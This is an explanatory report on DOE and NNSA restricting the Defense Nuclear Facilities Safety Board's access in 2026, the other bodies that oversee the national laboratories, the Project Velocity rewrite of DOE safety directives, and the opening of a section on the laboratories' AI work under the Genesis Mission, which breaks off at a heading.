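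Summers also delegated some of his authority to senior officials at the Board, including the power to set reporting requirements. DNFSB (2025) told Energy Secretary Chris Wright about the delegation in a letter of 17 October and listed the items the department owed, seven of which were already overdue. The Board set three new reporting requirements in the last nine days of Summers's term, and work on them was under way when he left.

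### Does the department still have to answer?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Wright in a letter of 29 April 2026 that some career officials at the department had said it was not answering certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum. Lee replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that Summers and the Board had properly delegated the necessary powers.

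The officials have a reasonable argument about new reporting requirements. Congress let a chair act without a quorum for one year, including to set reporting requirements, which implies that the chair could not do so afterwards. The statute's delegation clause covers hiring, organisation and spending, but not reporting requirements. The department could therefore argue that a requirement the Board set after 31 January 2026 does not bind the Secretary. The Board thinks the delegation is enough, but the statute is unclear on whether the delegation can remain valid after that year.

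However, this excuses little of what the department has left unanswered. Of the five new reporting requirements it missed in the first half of 2026, two came from letters the Board sent in 2022 and 2023, when it had a quorum. A third, on the Pantex investigation, dates from Summers's last full day, and the other two came after the year ended. Ordinary document requests are a separate matter, because the Board's staff have made these themselves for more than three decades.

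Strangely, the argument would also mean that an administration could release the department from its duty to answer by leaving the Board's seats empty, since the President appoints both the Secretary and the Board's members.

### The memorandum of 10 March 2026

James McConnell, a senior NNSA official, and Greg Sosson, who manages field operations for the department's nuclear clean-up office, sent the memorandum to 17 officials at the field offices. Their argument was about what Congress had authorised the Board to do, and they did not mention the quorum.

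They wrote that the department must cooperate fully with everything the law authorises the Board to do, and that staff should remain professional. But field offices had complained that the Board's staff sometimes sought access, or claimed jurisdiction, beyond what the law allowed. The President and the Secretary have their own duty to protect health, safety and security, which also covers nuclear weapons, non-defence nuclear buildings and non-nuclear work, all outside the Board's authority. They must also protect sensitive information and the confidentiality of their own deliberations. On this view, field staff should not have to guess where the limits are.

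This is a fair case for giving staff some guidance, although McConnell and Sosson gave no example of a request that had gone too far. Some of the memorandum is also plainly correct. The Board is an adviser, so a site manager may ignore a Board engineer who tries to direct work on the spot. The Board also has no authority over buildings that are not defense nuclear facilities. In its April letter, the Board did not dispute either point, but it objected to four others.

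### Who decides what the Board may see

McConnell and Sosson told field staff to look out for "overreach" and wrote that the department may sometimes find it appropriate to deny a request. The Board understood them to mean that the Secretary could decide for himself that the Board lacked jurisdiction and refuse it access.

Under the statute, the Board is entitled to whatever access it "considers necessary to carry out its responsibilities". The department can refuse access on two grounds, and a dispute about jurisdiction is not one of them. The wording on access is the same in a later release of the U.S. Code.

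The last few words of the access clause give the department some room to refuse a request. The Board decides what it needs, but only to carry out its own responsibilities, which Congress defined. If the Board asked to inspect a supercomputer, the department could reasonably answer that the machine is not a defense nuclear facility. Congress did not name anyone to settle such a dispute.

The department's reading is much weaker for documents. The definition limits which facilities the Board oversees, but one report can cover several buildings, and a fault in a non-nuclear building may affect a nuclear one next door. The Board can reasonably consider such a report necessary. If the department first removes whatever it thinks is irrelevant, the Board cannot check that judgement without seeing what was removed.

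The department could also refuse access on the need-to-know ground. Some of its lawyers read it broadly in 2020, but it fits a refusal to one employee better than a refusal to the whole Board.

### Draft standards and internal advice

The memorandum's most definite instruction was that the department and NNSA "shall not" give the Board executive deliberative information or drafts of orders, regulations or other requirements. McConnell and Sosson argued that the Board may review only standards that currently apply.

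The department could cite a phrase in the law to justify withholding drafts. The Board's first function is to review safety standards, including "all applicable" orders, regulations and requirements, and a draft does not yet apply to anyone. But the Board must also recommend changes to the content of standards, which is difficult without knowing what the department is planning. The access clause is also not limited to final documents.

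The Board's best evidence that it has a right to deliberative information is that Congress banned it from publishing such information after Order 140.1. The ban would have little purpose if the Board had no right to the information. The ban could be read as controlling only what the Board does with drafts it receives, without obliging the department to send them, but this reading is weak because Congress was responding to an order that had withheld them.

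As the Board pointed out, the department had also acknowledged the Board's right to deliberative information in the order that replaced 140.1, which was still in force, and in the 2022 agreement between the two agencies. McConnell and Sosson dealt with this by instructing staff to follow the memorandum wherever existing orders conflicted with it, until the department could rewrite those orders.

Their other argument, executive privilege, is harder to judge from the statute alone. Executive privilege is the right of a President, and to some extent of officials, to keep internal advice confidential. The Board did not discuss the President's privilege in its reply. But the Board is part of the executive branch, so sending it a draft does not give the document to Congress or the public.

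The instruction mattered because the department was revising its safety rules at the time. In December 2025 the Board's staff had asked for a draft revision of the main regulation protecting workers from radiation, and for a memorandum by the Secretary approving the removal of "as low as reasonably achievable" from all the department's rules. This is the principle that employers should reduce radiation doses where they reasonably can, even when the doses are already within the legal limits. The department had provided neither document by July 2026.

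### Information about weapons

McConnell and Sosson repeatedly cited the clause that keeps the safety of atomic weapons out of the Board's work. The Board objected that they had left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board access to the weapons information it needs.

The Board claims oversight only of assembling, taking apart and testing weapons, not of designing them. It cited a congressional report on the defence act for fiscal 1992 and 1993. According to the report, the Board would sometimes need weapons information, and the Secretary was expected to provide it.

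The omission is a serious fault in a document meant to explain the law to field staff. But the missing sentence is slightly narrower than the general access clause. It covers information that "is necessary", while the general clause covers what "the Board considers necessary", so the department has a stronger claim to a say in what the Board needs under the missing sentence. The boundary between the weapon's safety and the building's is also unclear in places. Equipment that tests a weapon's safety components while technicians work on the weapon could count as part of either.

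### Sending doubtful requests to headquarters

The memorandum's fourth disputed point was a procedure for field officials who think a request may fall outside the Board's authority, or who are unsure. They must not provide the information or commit staff to the request. They tell the Board that the department will review the request internally, then refer it to headquarters and the general counsel's office.

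Asking a lawyer about an unclear request is normal, and the law does not forbid it. But McConnell and Sosson set no time limit, which makes their memorandum harder to defend because the law requires "prompt" access. They also made doubt a reason to stop, so the safest choice for a cautious manager is to refer nearly everything. Extra layers of approval had already slowed responses at some sites under Order 140.1.

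Referral also makes refusals harder to count, because the reports to Congress cover only denials, and a request still under legal review has not been denied.

The Board's acting general counsel raised all these objections with the top lawyers at the department and NNSA on 18 March and asked for a meeting. They had not answered by 29 April. Lee then gave Wright 30 days to respond to the objections and either grant the outstanding requests or deny them himself.

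### Three reports to Congress

The Board's half-yearly report to Congress of July 2025 was only a few lines long because there were no denials (DNFSB, 2025). The January 2026 report, which the Department of Energy has posted on its website, also recorded no formal denials but listed five delays. The department later resolved one by delivering a report on equipment meant to prevent an explosion at a Hanford waste evaporator after an earthquake.

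By 10 July 2026, DNFSB (2026) was calling its access problems "the most significant in its history". Lee listed eight explicit denials in six months and wrote that Wright had not answered her April letter.

| What NNSA refused | When in 2026 | Reason, as the Board reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Place on a regular safety call between NNSA and its sites | January | Only for NNSA staff and contractors |
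| Nevada field office's safety and operations reports | Stopped in January, later sent redacted | Some contents not about defense nuclear facilities |
| Schedule of safety basis work in Nevada | Sent redacted in March | Same |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 | April | Deliberative or predecisional |
| Meetings on long-term building plans at NNSA sites | May and June | Predecisional, and largely about other kinds of facility |
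| Technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | June | For internal purposes only |
| Meetings to plan subcritical experiments | June | An internal review, with no reason given |
| Schedules of subcritical experiments | June | Beyond the Board's mission |

Three of the eight refusals were partial. NNSA sent the slides from the safety call, and it supplied the two sets of Nevada documents with parts blacked out. The Board also reported decisions by NNSA staff, although Lee had specifically asked for the Secretary's. But the reasons are specific, and in several cases the Board quoted NNSA's own words. The last reason in the table comes closest to a legal ground, but only if a lack of need can apply to the whole Board.

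The memorandum does not explain all the denials. NNSA had already removed the Board from the safety call and stopped the Nevada reports in January, so the memorandum partly gave a legal basis to denials that had begun before it.

Lee also listed 17 "constructive denials", her term for requests and deadlines the department had left unanswered for so long that it had in effect refused. Three had carried over from January, five were the newly missed reporting requirements, and nine were requests from the Board's staff. One of the nine was for a study of plutonium pit production that the department's own safety assessors had finished. Neither NNSA nor the department had sent it or refused to.

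"Constructive denial" does not appear in the Board's statute, and the department could fairly object that a late answer is not a refusal. Lee also included two requests that had become moot, such as one for a list of regulations the department might allow to expire. In May, about five months after the staff asked for the list, the department issued a rule adding expiry dates to several regulations, so the Board could no longer advise on which regulations to choose.

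### The Nevada site

Four of the eight explicit denials concern the Nevada National Security Site, and a fifth began there. NNSA uses the site for subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Much of this work takes place in the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE).

The Board has no resident inspector in Nevada, so its engineers depend on written reports, shared databases and remote meetings to know what is going on there. NNSA restricted all three in early 2026.

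NNSA stopped sending the field office's biweekly reports on 29 January and withdrew access to the site's databases in February, both without telling the Board's staff. On 16 March it removed the staff from the biweekly meetings on safety bases. The staff asked for access again each time. NNSA resumed the reports in late March but, citing the memorandum, blacked out everything it judged not to be about defense nuclear facilities. It said it was reviewing the request for the databases, and by July it had not replied about the meetings. The Board considers the withdrawal of database access a breach of the 2022 agreement.

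NNSA has some basis for the redactions, because part of the site's work has nothing to do with defense nuclear facilities and the Board has no authority over it. The Board replied that the redactions could hide information about the safety of facilities it does oversee. It also called them inefficient, since someone at NNSA has to go through each report before sending it.

A report's section about the whole site might describe an unreliable power supply or a shortage of firefighters, either of which could affect safety in a nuclear building. Neither side has published an example of a passage that NNSA blacked out wrongly, and the Board could hardly find one, because it can't see the blacked-out text.

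In May the restrictions extended to planning reviews. The Board's staff told the Nevada field office that they would attend a detailed review of the site's building plans, as they had since NNSA began these reviews a decade earlier. Officials at the reviews decide which buildings and safety systems to upgrade first. The field office refused to admit the staff, and in June NNSA barred the Board from all the reviews.

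NNSA also refused to let the Board observe the council that plans the subcritical experiments, or to send the Board the council's latest schedule. The Board's staff received these schedules until February 2025 and used them to see what hazardous work was coming. Without them, the staff may learn of an experiment too late to review the preparations.

The same thing had already happened with fire protection at PULSE. In 2025 NNSA leaders were considering an exemption from the department's requirements for automatic fire suppression, underground facilities and the protection of people in a fire. NNSA's own experts had compared the alternatives and concluded that an exemption was not technically justified. The Board's staff also had concerns and tried for five months to arrange a discussion. While they waited, NNSA's leaders approved the exemption with conditions.

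NNSA was entitled to make that decision, and the Board could not have stopped it. But Congress gave the Board the job of advising on new defense nuclear facilities before the department builds them, and a five-month delay prevented that here. The department never denied the request, so the January report to Congress could list it only as a delay.

### The safety review that stopped at Pantex

The Board's staff asked NNSA for 33 documents for their review of the electrical testers that technicians at Pantex use to check some of a weapon's safety components. Thirteen of the documents were from Sandia National Laboratories. NNSA paused its support for the review on 11 March, the day McConnell and Sosson signed their memorandum, to consider whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. NNSA had not announced a conclusion by July, and the Board told Congress that it had been unable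 to do the review.

NNSA's legal argument, if it has one, is presumably that testing a weapon's safety components concerns the safety of the weapon. But the department already treats the testers as part of the plant's safety. They belong to a programme that the Pantex safety basis relies on to protect workers and the public. If the Board may review that safety basis, it's hard to see why it may not review the equipment the safety basis depends on.

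The denial over the two exemptions at Pantex is even harder to defend, because permanently excusing a facility from the federal rules on safety bases is a significant step. NNSA had approved such exemptions for a secure area called Zone 4 and for a project to build new capacity for staging nuclear material. The Board asked for the expert reviews behind the approvals, and NNSA refused to provide them on 2 June.

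There may be good technical reasons for the exemptions. But NNSA had already made the decision, so the Board was not asking to influence a draft. It wanted to know whether the decision had a sound basis, which is close to its main job.

### What has happened since July

The department did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the July letter, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). Its fullest public explanation is therefore still the March memorandum, which the Board made public by attaching it to the April letter.

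The strongest political reaction came from New Mexico, which has Los Alamos, Sandia and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. On 16 September a bipartisan committee of the state legislature, which has no authority over the department, unanimously approved a letter to Trump and Wright about "the collapse in communication and cooperation" between the department and the Board. The committee's chair, Jeff Steinborn, called on both men to restore the Board's full access, as nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026) reported.

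Congress can decide what the Board may see, and its defence committees receive the Board's reports. On the same day as the New Mexico vote, Senator Patty Murray of Washington state and Representative Marcy Kaptur of Ohio wrote to Wright, but their letter was about how the department was rewriting its safety directives. In October the Arms Control Association, a non-governmental group, held a briefing on the wider subject, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

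On November 23, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still did not have full access to the Nevada site.

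## Who oversees the laboratory work that the Board cannot reach?

Even with full access, the Board would see only part of the work at the national laboratories, because its authority is limited to defense nuclear facilities. That leaves out most of the accelerators, chemistry and biology laboratories and computing centres. Other bodies oversee this work, but those with a broad remit either belong to DOE or can only make recommendations. The outside bodies that can enforce rules each cover a particular hazard, such as toxic waste or dangerous germs.

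### What lies outside the Board's authority

DOE has 17 national laboratories. Ten belong to its Office of Science and do basic research in the physical sciences, while NNSA has three, according to GAO. The Board's list of active sites includes only one of the ten science laboratories, Oak Ridge. The other nine include Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The Board has no authority over a research reactor that does no defence work, however much radioactive material it holds.

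At the three weapons laboratories, the Board oversees some buildings but not others. A chemical explosion at Los Alamos or an infection in a Livermore biology laboratory would normally fall outside its jurisdiction unless it threatened a nearby nuclear building.

Accelerators can give people dangerous doses of radiation, but DOE regulates its own accelerators through an internal order. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the list of orders in the laboratory's contract, lists a new version of that order, effective 18 August 2026.

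DOE's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) counts 4,027 incident reports over four years, including 1,814 from NNSA and 519 from the Office of Science. The Office of Science total is about one report every three days, so incidents are routine outside the weapons programme too. The counts are only a rough guide to how often things go wrong, and they can't rank sites by danger, because some reports are for information only and a careful laboratory may file more reports than a careless one.

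The main overseers of this work are:

| Overseer | What it covers | Outside DOE? | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Safety and security across DOE | No | It can demand access, but managers decide on corrections |
| DOE's worker safety rule | Contractors' workers, in nuclear and other buildings | No | Yes, through fines |
| DOE Inspector General | Fraud, waste and management in any DOE programme | Partly | It can demand records but only recommend changes |
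| GAO | Any DOE programme | Yes | No |
| Environmental regulators, federal and state | Hazardous waste, emissions and discharges | Yes | Yes, through permits, orders and fines |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Listed germs and toxins | Yes | Yes, through registration and penalties |

### The department's own inspectors

The Office of Enterprise Assessments comes closest to doing the Board's job for the whole department. It is independent in the sense that it does not run programmes or write policy, but it reports to the Secretary's office. *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), the DOE order that governs the office, calls the department a "self-regulating agency". Deputy Secretary James Danly approved the order on 5 August 2026.

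The office starts an inspection, which DOE calls an appraisal, by looking for other reviews of the same subject. It agrees a schedule with the managers it will inspect and sends them a plan. After the visit, the managers check the draft for factual errors, and in a major appraisal the head of the programme can add a written response. The office publishes the final report unless it contains classified or otherwise restricted information. Unresolved disputes over the schedule or a finding can go to the Deputy Secretary, who is also responsible for delivering the programmes.

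Once the report is out, the managers write and approve their own plan for fixing the problems. The office has more influence in an emergency. If its inspectors find an imminent danger, they must tell the responsible manager as soon as possible and confirm it in writing within 24 hours. The contractor must then take immediate protective measures and report on them within five working days. Managers who think the inspectors have exaggerated the danger can take the dispute to a more senior official.

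The order also bars the office from assessing any topic that someone else assessed in the previous 12 months or plans to assess in the next 12, and from duplicating anything "subject to Contractor Assurance Systems", the contractors' programmes for checking their own work. Contractors are supposed to check nearly everything they do, so a strict reading would leave the office very little to inspect. But the order also tells the office to evaluate those systems and lets it look into serious doubts about an earlier assessment. In practice, the limit will probably depend on how scheduling disputes are resolved.

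Avoiding overlap makes sense because the same engineers have to answer every set of inspectors, but a second review can be valuable. At Hanford, the department reviewed safety culture twice within about two years, and the second review found the reluctance to speak up that the first had played down.

Relying on contractors' own checks is also risky. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, a 2026 report found that DOE had never defined what makes a contractor assurance system effective, although its policy has required oversight of these systems since 2016. The Board pointed out the same gap in 2022. Field offices at Hanford and Idaho rated their contractors' systems effective. Yet a review at Hanford found that nearly 40 per cent of the high-priority problems it sampled had been closed improperly or documented poorly, and Idaho's contractor reported 15 radiological events in eight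 months that put workers at risk of overexposure.

Science laboratories are also a low priority for internal inspection. In DOE's *HSS Message* (2010), the office then in charge of inspections said it would concentrate on the most hazardous nuclear buildings and the most sensitive security sites, with smaller teams and less time on site. The 2026 order sets much the same priorities. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, but it means that the buildings the Board cannot oversee are mostly the ones that DOE's inspectors visit least. For computing, the office's main concern is cybersecurity.

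### The worker safety rule

The department's strongest tool for non-nuclear work is its worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851. It applies to contractors at DOE sites and covers biological hazards as well as ordinary industrial ones such as fire, electricity and chemicals. It is a federal regulation, so DOE can fine a contractor for breaking it.

The rule exists because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most private workplaces, generally leaves DOE's contractors to DOE. The department that hires a contractor and sets its production targets therefore also decides whether to fine it for unsafe work. A fine can be awkward for DOE, which pays nearly all of a laboratory's costs and may have set the deadline that caused the problem.

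In January, AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026), from a professional association for workplace health, reported that DOE wanted to remove several sections of the rule. The department was responding to a May 2025 executive order on speeding up advanced nuclear reactors, but the rule protects workers in every kind of laboratory. DOE had to publish the proposal because it was amending a regulation, but it can change its internal orders without a public comment period, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

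### The auditors

DOE's Inspector General works inside the department but also reports to Congress, and can look into any programme. It can demand records, so it is better placed than the Board to get information that managers would rather withhold, but it cannot order them to change anything.

GAO is fully outside the department and can tell Congress when the department's rules conflict with the law, as its 2020 review of Order 140.1 showed. But its auditors normally come when Congress asks a question, and do not monitor laboratories continuously. DOE's contract management has been on GAO's list of high-risk government activities since 1990, which suggests that DOE can tolerate GAO's criticism for decades.

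Both bodies mostly check whether the department manages its money, contracts and rules properly, so neither is a substitute for the Board's engineers. An auditor might find that a laboratory has no working system for approving hazardous experiments, but would be unlikely to notice that a particular experiment was about to go wrong.

### Regulators who can enforce the law

Environmental law gives outsiders power over the laboratories. Since the 1984 ruling on Y-12, DOE has had to follow hazardous waste law, and in 1992 Congress made clear that states could fine federal sites for breaking it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states also enforce limits on air pollution and water discharges. These laws apply to science laboratories as well as weapons plants.

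Environmental review is a much weaker check, because DOE does the review itself. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's likely effects before going ahead, and each agency writes its own procedures. DOE now publishes most of its procedures on its website, outside the Code of Federal Regulations. In June 2026 it adopted two exclusions from the Department of Agriculture, covering categories of project that normally need no detailed study (DOE, 2026).

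The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the health and agriculture departments, regulates a list of germs and toxins that could cause serious harm. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and inspectors can suspend its registration. The programme covers Livermore as it would a university. After Livermore broke the rules on shipping anthrax in 2005, the University of California, which ran the laboratory at the time, paid a $450,000 penalty. The programme's weakness is that it may not cover experiments with unlisted organisms. Oversight of those experiments then falls mainly to DOE's worker safety rule and the laboratory's own biosafety committee.

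### New Mexico and the 2,600 drums

New Mexico's environment department can go further than the Board because it has enforcement powers. On 4 December 2026, it moved to revoke the hazardous waste permit of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the country's only underground repository for nuclear waste, and issued an order declaring an "imminent and substantial endangerment" at Los Alamos, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026).

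The dispute concerns 2,600 drums of contaminated lab coats, gloves, tools and debris that are still at Los Alamos. James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, said DOE had failed to give them priority and that wildfires increased the danger. In 2011 a fire came within miles of the drums, which the laboratory was storing above ground in tents. DOE then agreed to ship them to the repository first, but missed a 2014 deadline. The state's new order requires a full inventory and sets a deadline of 31 December 2031 for removing the drums, with possible fines of $5,000 a day.

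DOE did not immediately respond to the announcement. Federal officials have said before that the drums are protected. A contractor at the laboratory reported a record 89 shipments of old waste by the end of September, more than double the year before.

The fines would come to about $1.8 million a year, which DOE could easily afford. The permit matters much more, because the repository takes waste from more than a dozen sites. But the permit is hard for the state to use as leverage, because closing the repository would leave no place to send the Los Alamos drums. The repository will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit and holds public hearings. The state is more likely to impose tougher conditions than to close the repository, since Kenney said the whole permit would be open to revision.

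The Board can also examine the drums and the repository, but it could only have advised DOE to move the waste, whereas New Mexico can set a deadline and punish delay. The state's power depends on the chemicals in the drums, because it regulates hazardous waste and DOE regulates its own radioactive material. If the drums had held only radioactive waste, New Mexico would have had a much weaker case. The state has no comparable power over an experiment that produces no hazardous waste or pollution.

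### How outside regulation nearly arrived

In the 1990s DOE nearly gave up regulating itself. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee on the question in January 1995, led by John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA. That December the committee recommended that an existing outside agency, either the NRC or a restructured Board, regulate essentially all safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. A year later O'Leary chose the NRC and proposed transferring regulation to it over about ten years.

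Her successor, Federico Peña, agreed with the NRC in November 1997 to test the idea first. NRC staff carried out "simulated regulation" at three places: Lawrence Berkeley, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. They inspected each one as if it held an NRC licence and worked out what it would have to change, but had no power to enforce anything. OSHA took part to look at worker safety.

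In 1999 the NRC's staff concluded that the commission could handle most of the issues under its existing rules, and that the facilities would need few changes. This finding could support either side, because a laboratory that needs few changes is cheap to license but also has less to gain in safety. Bill Richardson, who had replaced Peña, decided that the costs would outweigh the benefits and dropped the plan.

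Much of the cost depended on what DOE did with its own inspectors. If it withdrew them, NRC oversight would replace an existing expense, but if it kept them, every laboratory would have two sets of overseers and paperwork. The pilots could not show which DOE would do, and they covered three fairly simple facilities, which made them a poor guide to the cost of licensing an old plutonium plant. They were better evidence for the science laboratories, since one pilot was at Berkeley.

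In the early 2000s Congress had the NRC and OSHA inspect the ten science laboratories to find out what outside regulation would cost, but it never passed a law to introduce such regulation. Instead, in the defence act for fiscal 2003, it told DOE to write its own enforceable worker safety rule, which DOE issued in 2006 as 10 CFR 851. The rule gave laboratory workers legal protection similar to OSHA's, but DOE stayed in charge of it.

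Michigan Public reported that DOE's rules used to cover only a handful of reactors on government property, but will now cover every reactor built under its Reactor Pilot Program, including those outside the national laboratories. Private reactors that would normally need an NRC licence can therefore come under DOE's rules.

The NRC is also rewriting its own rules, so handing the laboratories to it would mean something different now than it did in 1999. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations and 27 separate rulemakings under a single executive order in a September 2026 letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). In July the NRC proposed fixed dose thresholds to replace its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle that DOE is also removing from its own rules. The NRC would also let employers average some workers'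 doses over several years and allow higher public dose limits in certain cases.

ProPublica reported that supporters of the changes blame cautious regulators for how few nuclear plants the country builds. Murray and Kaptur said they supported efficient regulation but asked the NRC to show that each replacement would protect people at least as well. The NRC is still separate from DOE, which runs the laboratories, and can still legally refuse a licence. But some differences between its standards and DOE's are disappearing.

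### Project Velocity

DOE's internal orders cover much of what regulations do not, from accelerators to accident reports. In 2026 DOE rewrote dozens of them at once under an initiative called Project Velocity. The initiative began with a memorandum of 17 October 2025, and by May 2026 officials were reviewing about 80 orders, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). On 17 March 2026 the Board wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that it could not tell which safety standards it would be reviewing that year, because DOE had changed how it managed revisions. It asked for a briefing and urged the department to keep its usual process for collecting comments from safety experts.

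DOE announced the new directives on 13 August. According to a later letter from Kaptur and Murray, it had revised 46 and cancelled four. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives a total of about 58, of which 34 were in the laboratory's contract. Neither source explains the difference. Berkeley Lab also called this the first phase, so more changes may follow.

DOE gave its reasons in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). It argued that outdated and duplicate requirements took up scientists' time, and that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had criticised the complexity of its directives for more than three decades. It promised to keep strong protections for workers, the public and the environment.

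This has some merit. The commission that Congress ordered had also heard complaints about excessive requirements in 2015. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore made a more specific case in January 2026, according to *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore. They said that DOE's rules have typically come in response to particular incidents, which makes them hard to remove even when people find them a burden. They wanted to rely more on commercial standards where the hazards were low. Tri-Valley CAREs replied that many of those incidents were serious accidents and that the resulting rules had made the sites safer.

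Both points can be true of different rules, so the argument has to be settled one rule at a time. That is hard for outsiders because the department has not published a reason for each change.

### The orders that disappeared

Kaptur and Murray did not name the four cancelled directives. But four safety orders left Fermilab's contract on 18 August, five days after the announcement, and the contract lists no newer versions of them. They match the letter's complaints well and are probably the same four:

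- **Order 232.2A** made sites notify DOE of events that could harm people, the environment or national security, using 70 common criteria.
- **Order 231.1B** covered wider reporting on safety and health, including injuries and illnesses.
- **Order 442.2** gave employees a formal way to pursue a technical disagreement about safety.
- **Order 252.1A** set out how DOE develops technical standards and when it should use industry ones.

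The most surprising loss is the incident reporting order. In January 2026 DOE called the reporting system a "foundational" tool for learning and improvement. DOE left incident reporting out of the nuclear safety regulation it wrote in 2000 partly because a separate order covered it, and promised that such orders "will be retained", according to a passage that DOE staff later quoted.

Reporting will not necessarily stop. A revised order that DOE (2026) approved on the same day as the new inspection rules still requires DOE's safety office to collect and analyse incident reports, and contractors to share lessons that could help other sites. The Office of Nuclear Energy, which oversees Idaho National Laboratory, has had its own reporting order, *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (DOE, 2025), since August 2025. A contractor also remains bound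 by a cancelled order until DOE changes the contract, although in Fermilab's case that took less than a week.

DOE may lose its common criteria for what counts as an incident. If each laboratory sets its own, a drop in reported incidents could mean safer work or just less reporting. Headquarters would then find it harder to produce a comparison like the one it published in January, and harder to notice that several laboratories had the same faulty equipment.

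The cancelled order on technical disagreements matters for people like the engineers at Hanford, some of whom said supervisors had warned them against using the formal process. Fermilab's contract still includes a general programme for employees' concerns, but a complaints office is not the best place to settle whether a calculation is wrong, which is the kind of question the order covered.

DOE has a better case on technical standards. According to the American Nuclear Society's *EHSS and the DOE's Technical Standards Program* (2026), a report on a talk in May, any one programme manager could block a new standard at the last stage. The speaker called this a "veto process" and said DOE was looking for a better one. A faster process could also help the Board, since two of its open recommendations are waiting for new standards or directives.

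### Who had a say

DOE's previous big reform of its safety directives, in 2010, took about 18 months. DOE's *Project Management Plan* required officials to justify each change in writing, circulate a draft across the department and deal with the comments. Project Velocity took about ten months from the October memorandum to the new orders. The department said it had worked with laboratory leaders and subject matter experts, but did not identify them or say whether workers had any input.

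According to DOE, representatives of the laboratory directors' council already formally advise the board that reviews the department's directives, though they have no vote. This is reasonable, because the directors know which rules waste time. But they also run the organisations that the rules are meant to control, and the Safety Board, which has no such interest, had trouble finding out what was changing.

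On 20 November 2026, Kaptur and Murray asked the department's acting Inspector General, Sarah Nelson, to investigate. They are the senior minority members of the House and Senate subcommittees that fund DOE. Their letter, also on the Senate Appropriations Committee website, asks four things:

- whether contractors had undue influence, or wrote any of the new wording themselves
- what safety analysis DOE did, and whether cutting costs was the main aim
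- whether the changes weaken federal oversight of contractors
- whether DOE will now be slower to notice accidents, delays and rising costs

The second question is probably the most useful, because the Inspector General can answer it by checking whether certain documents exist. If DOE assessed the risk of dropping its incident reporting order, the Inspector General should be able to find the assessment. Kaptur and Murray asked for a briefing within 30 days on how the office would carry out the review and how long it would take. The Inspector General can publish the findings, but only DOE or Congress could restore the old orders.

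## What AI work are the laboratories doing, and who checks its safety?

The national laboratories use AI to choose experiments, draft safety documents and search weapons archives, and DOE is paying for robots that will run some experiments on their own. Much of the new work is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. The usual safety rules still cover the buildings and the people in them, but DOE does nearly all the safety checks on the AI, and no outside regulator has general authority over the laboratories' AI.

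### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project and makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out within DOE. The programme centres on a computing platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to cloud services, government datasets and scientific foundation models, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The platform must also provide AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little human direction, to explore designs, assess experimental results and automate routine work. It must also include tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI runs or helps to run.

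The order gave the Secretary these deadlines:

- **23 January 2026:** a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges
- **22 February:** a list of the computing resources available
- **24 March:** a first set of data and models, and a plan for adding outside data securely
- **22 July:** a review of which laboratories have robots that could carry out AI-directed experiments
- **21 August:** an attempt to show the platform working on at least one challenge
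- **24 November:** the first yearly report to the President

A year later, there were 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). DOE had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into service at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The fact sheet calls AI "SI" because a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

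The Genesis Mission's total funding is harder to determine. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put it at $5 billion in July. DOE counts $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, which may overlap with that total. The research competitions are much smaller. One in March offered $293 million and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported another $159 million in October for larger, second-phase projects. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

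Two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 Genesis Mission projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026). In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it developed with AI and 3D printing to get from design to flight much faster. Idaho National Laboratory leads a group of 32 partners that will apply AI to every stage of a nuclear plant's life, including licensing.

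### What the order requires on safety

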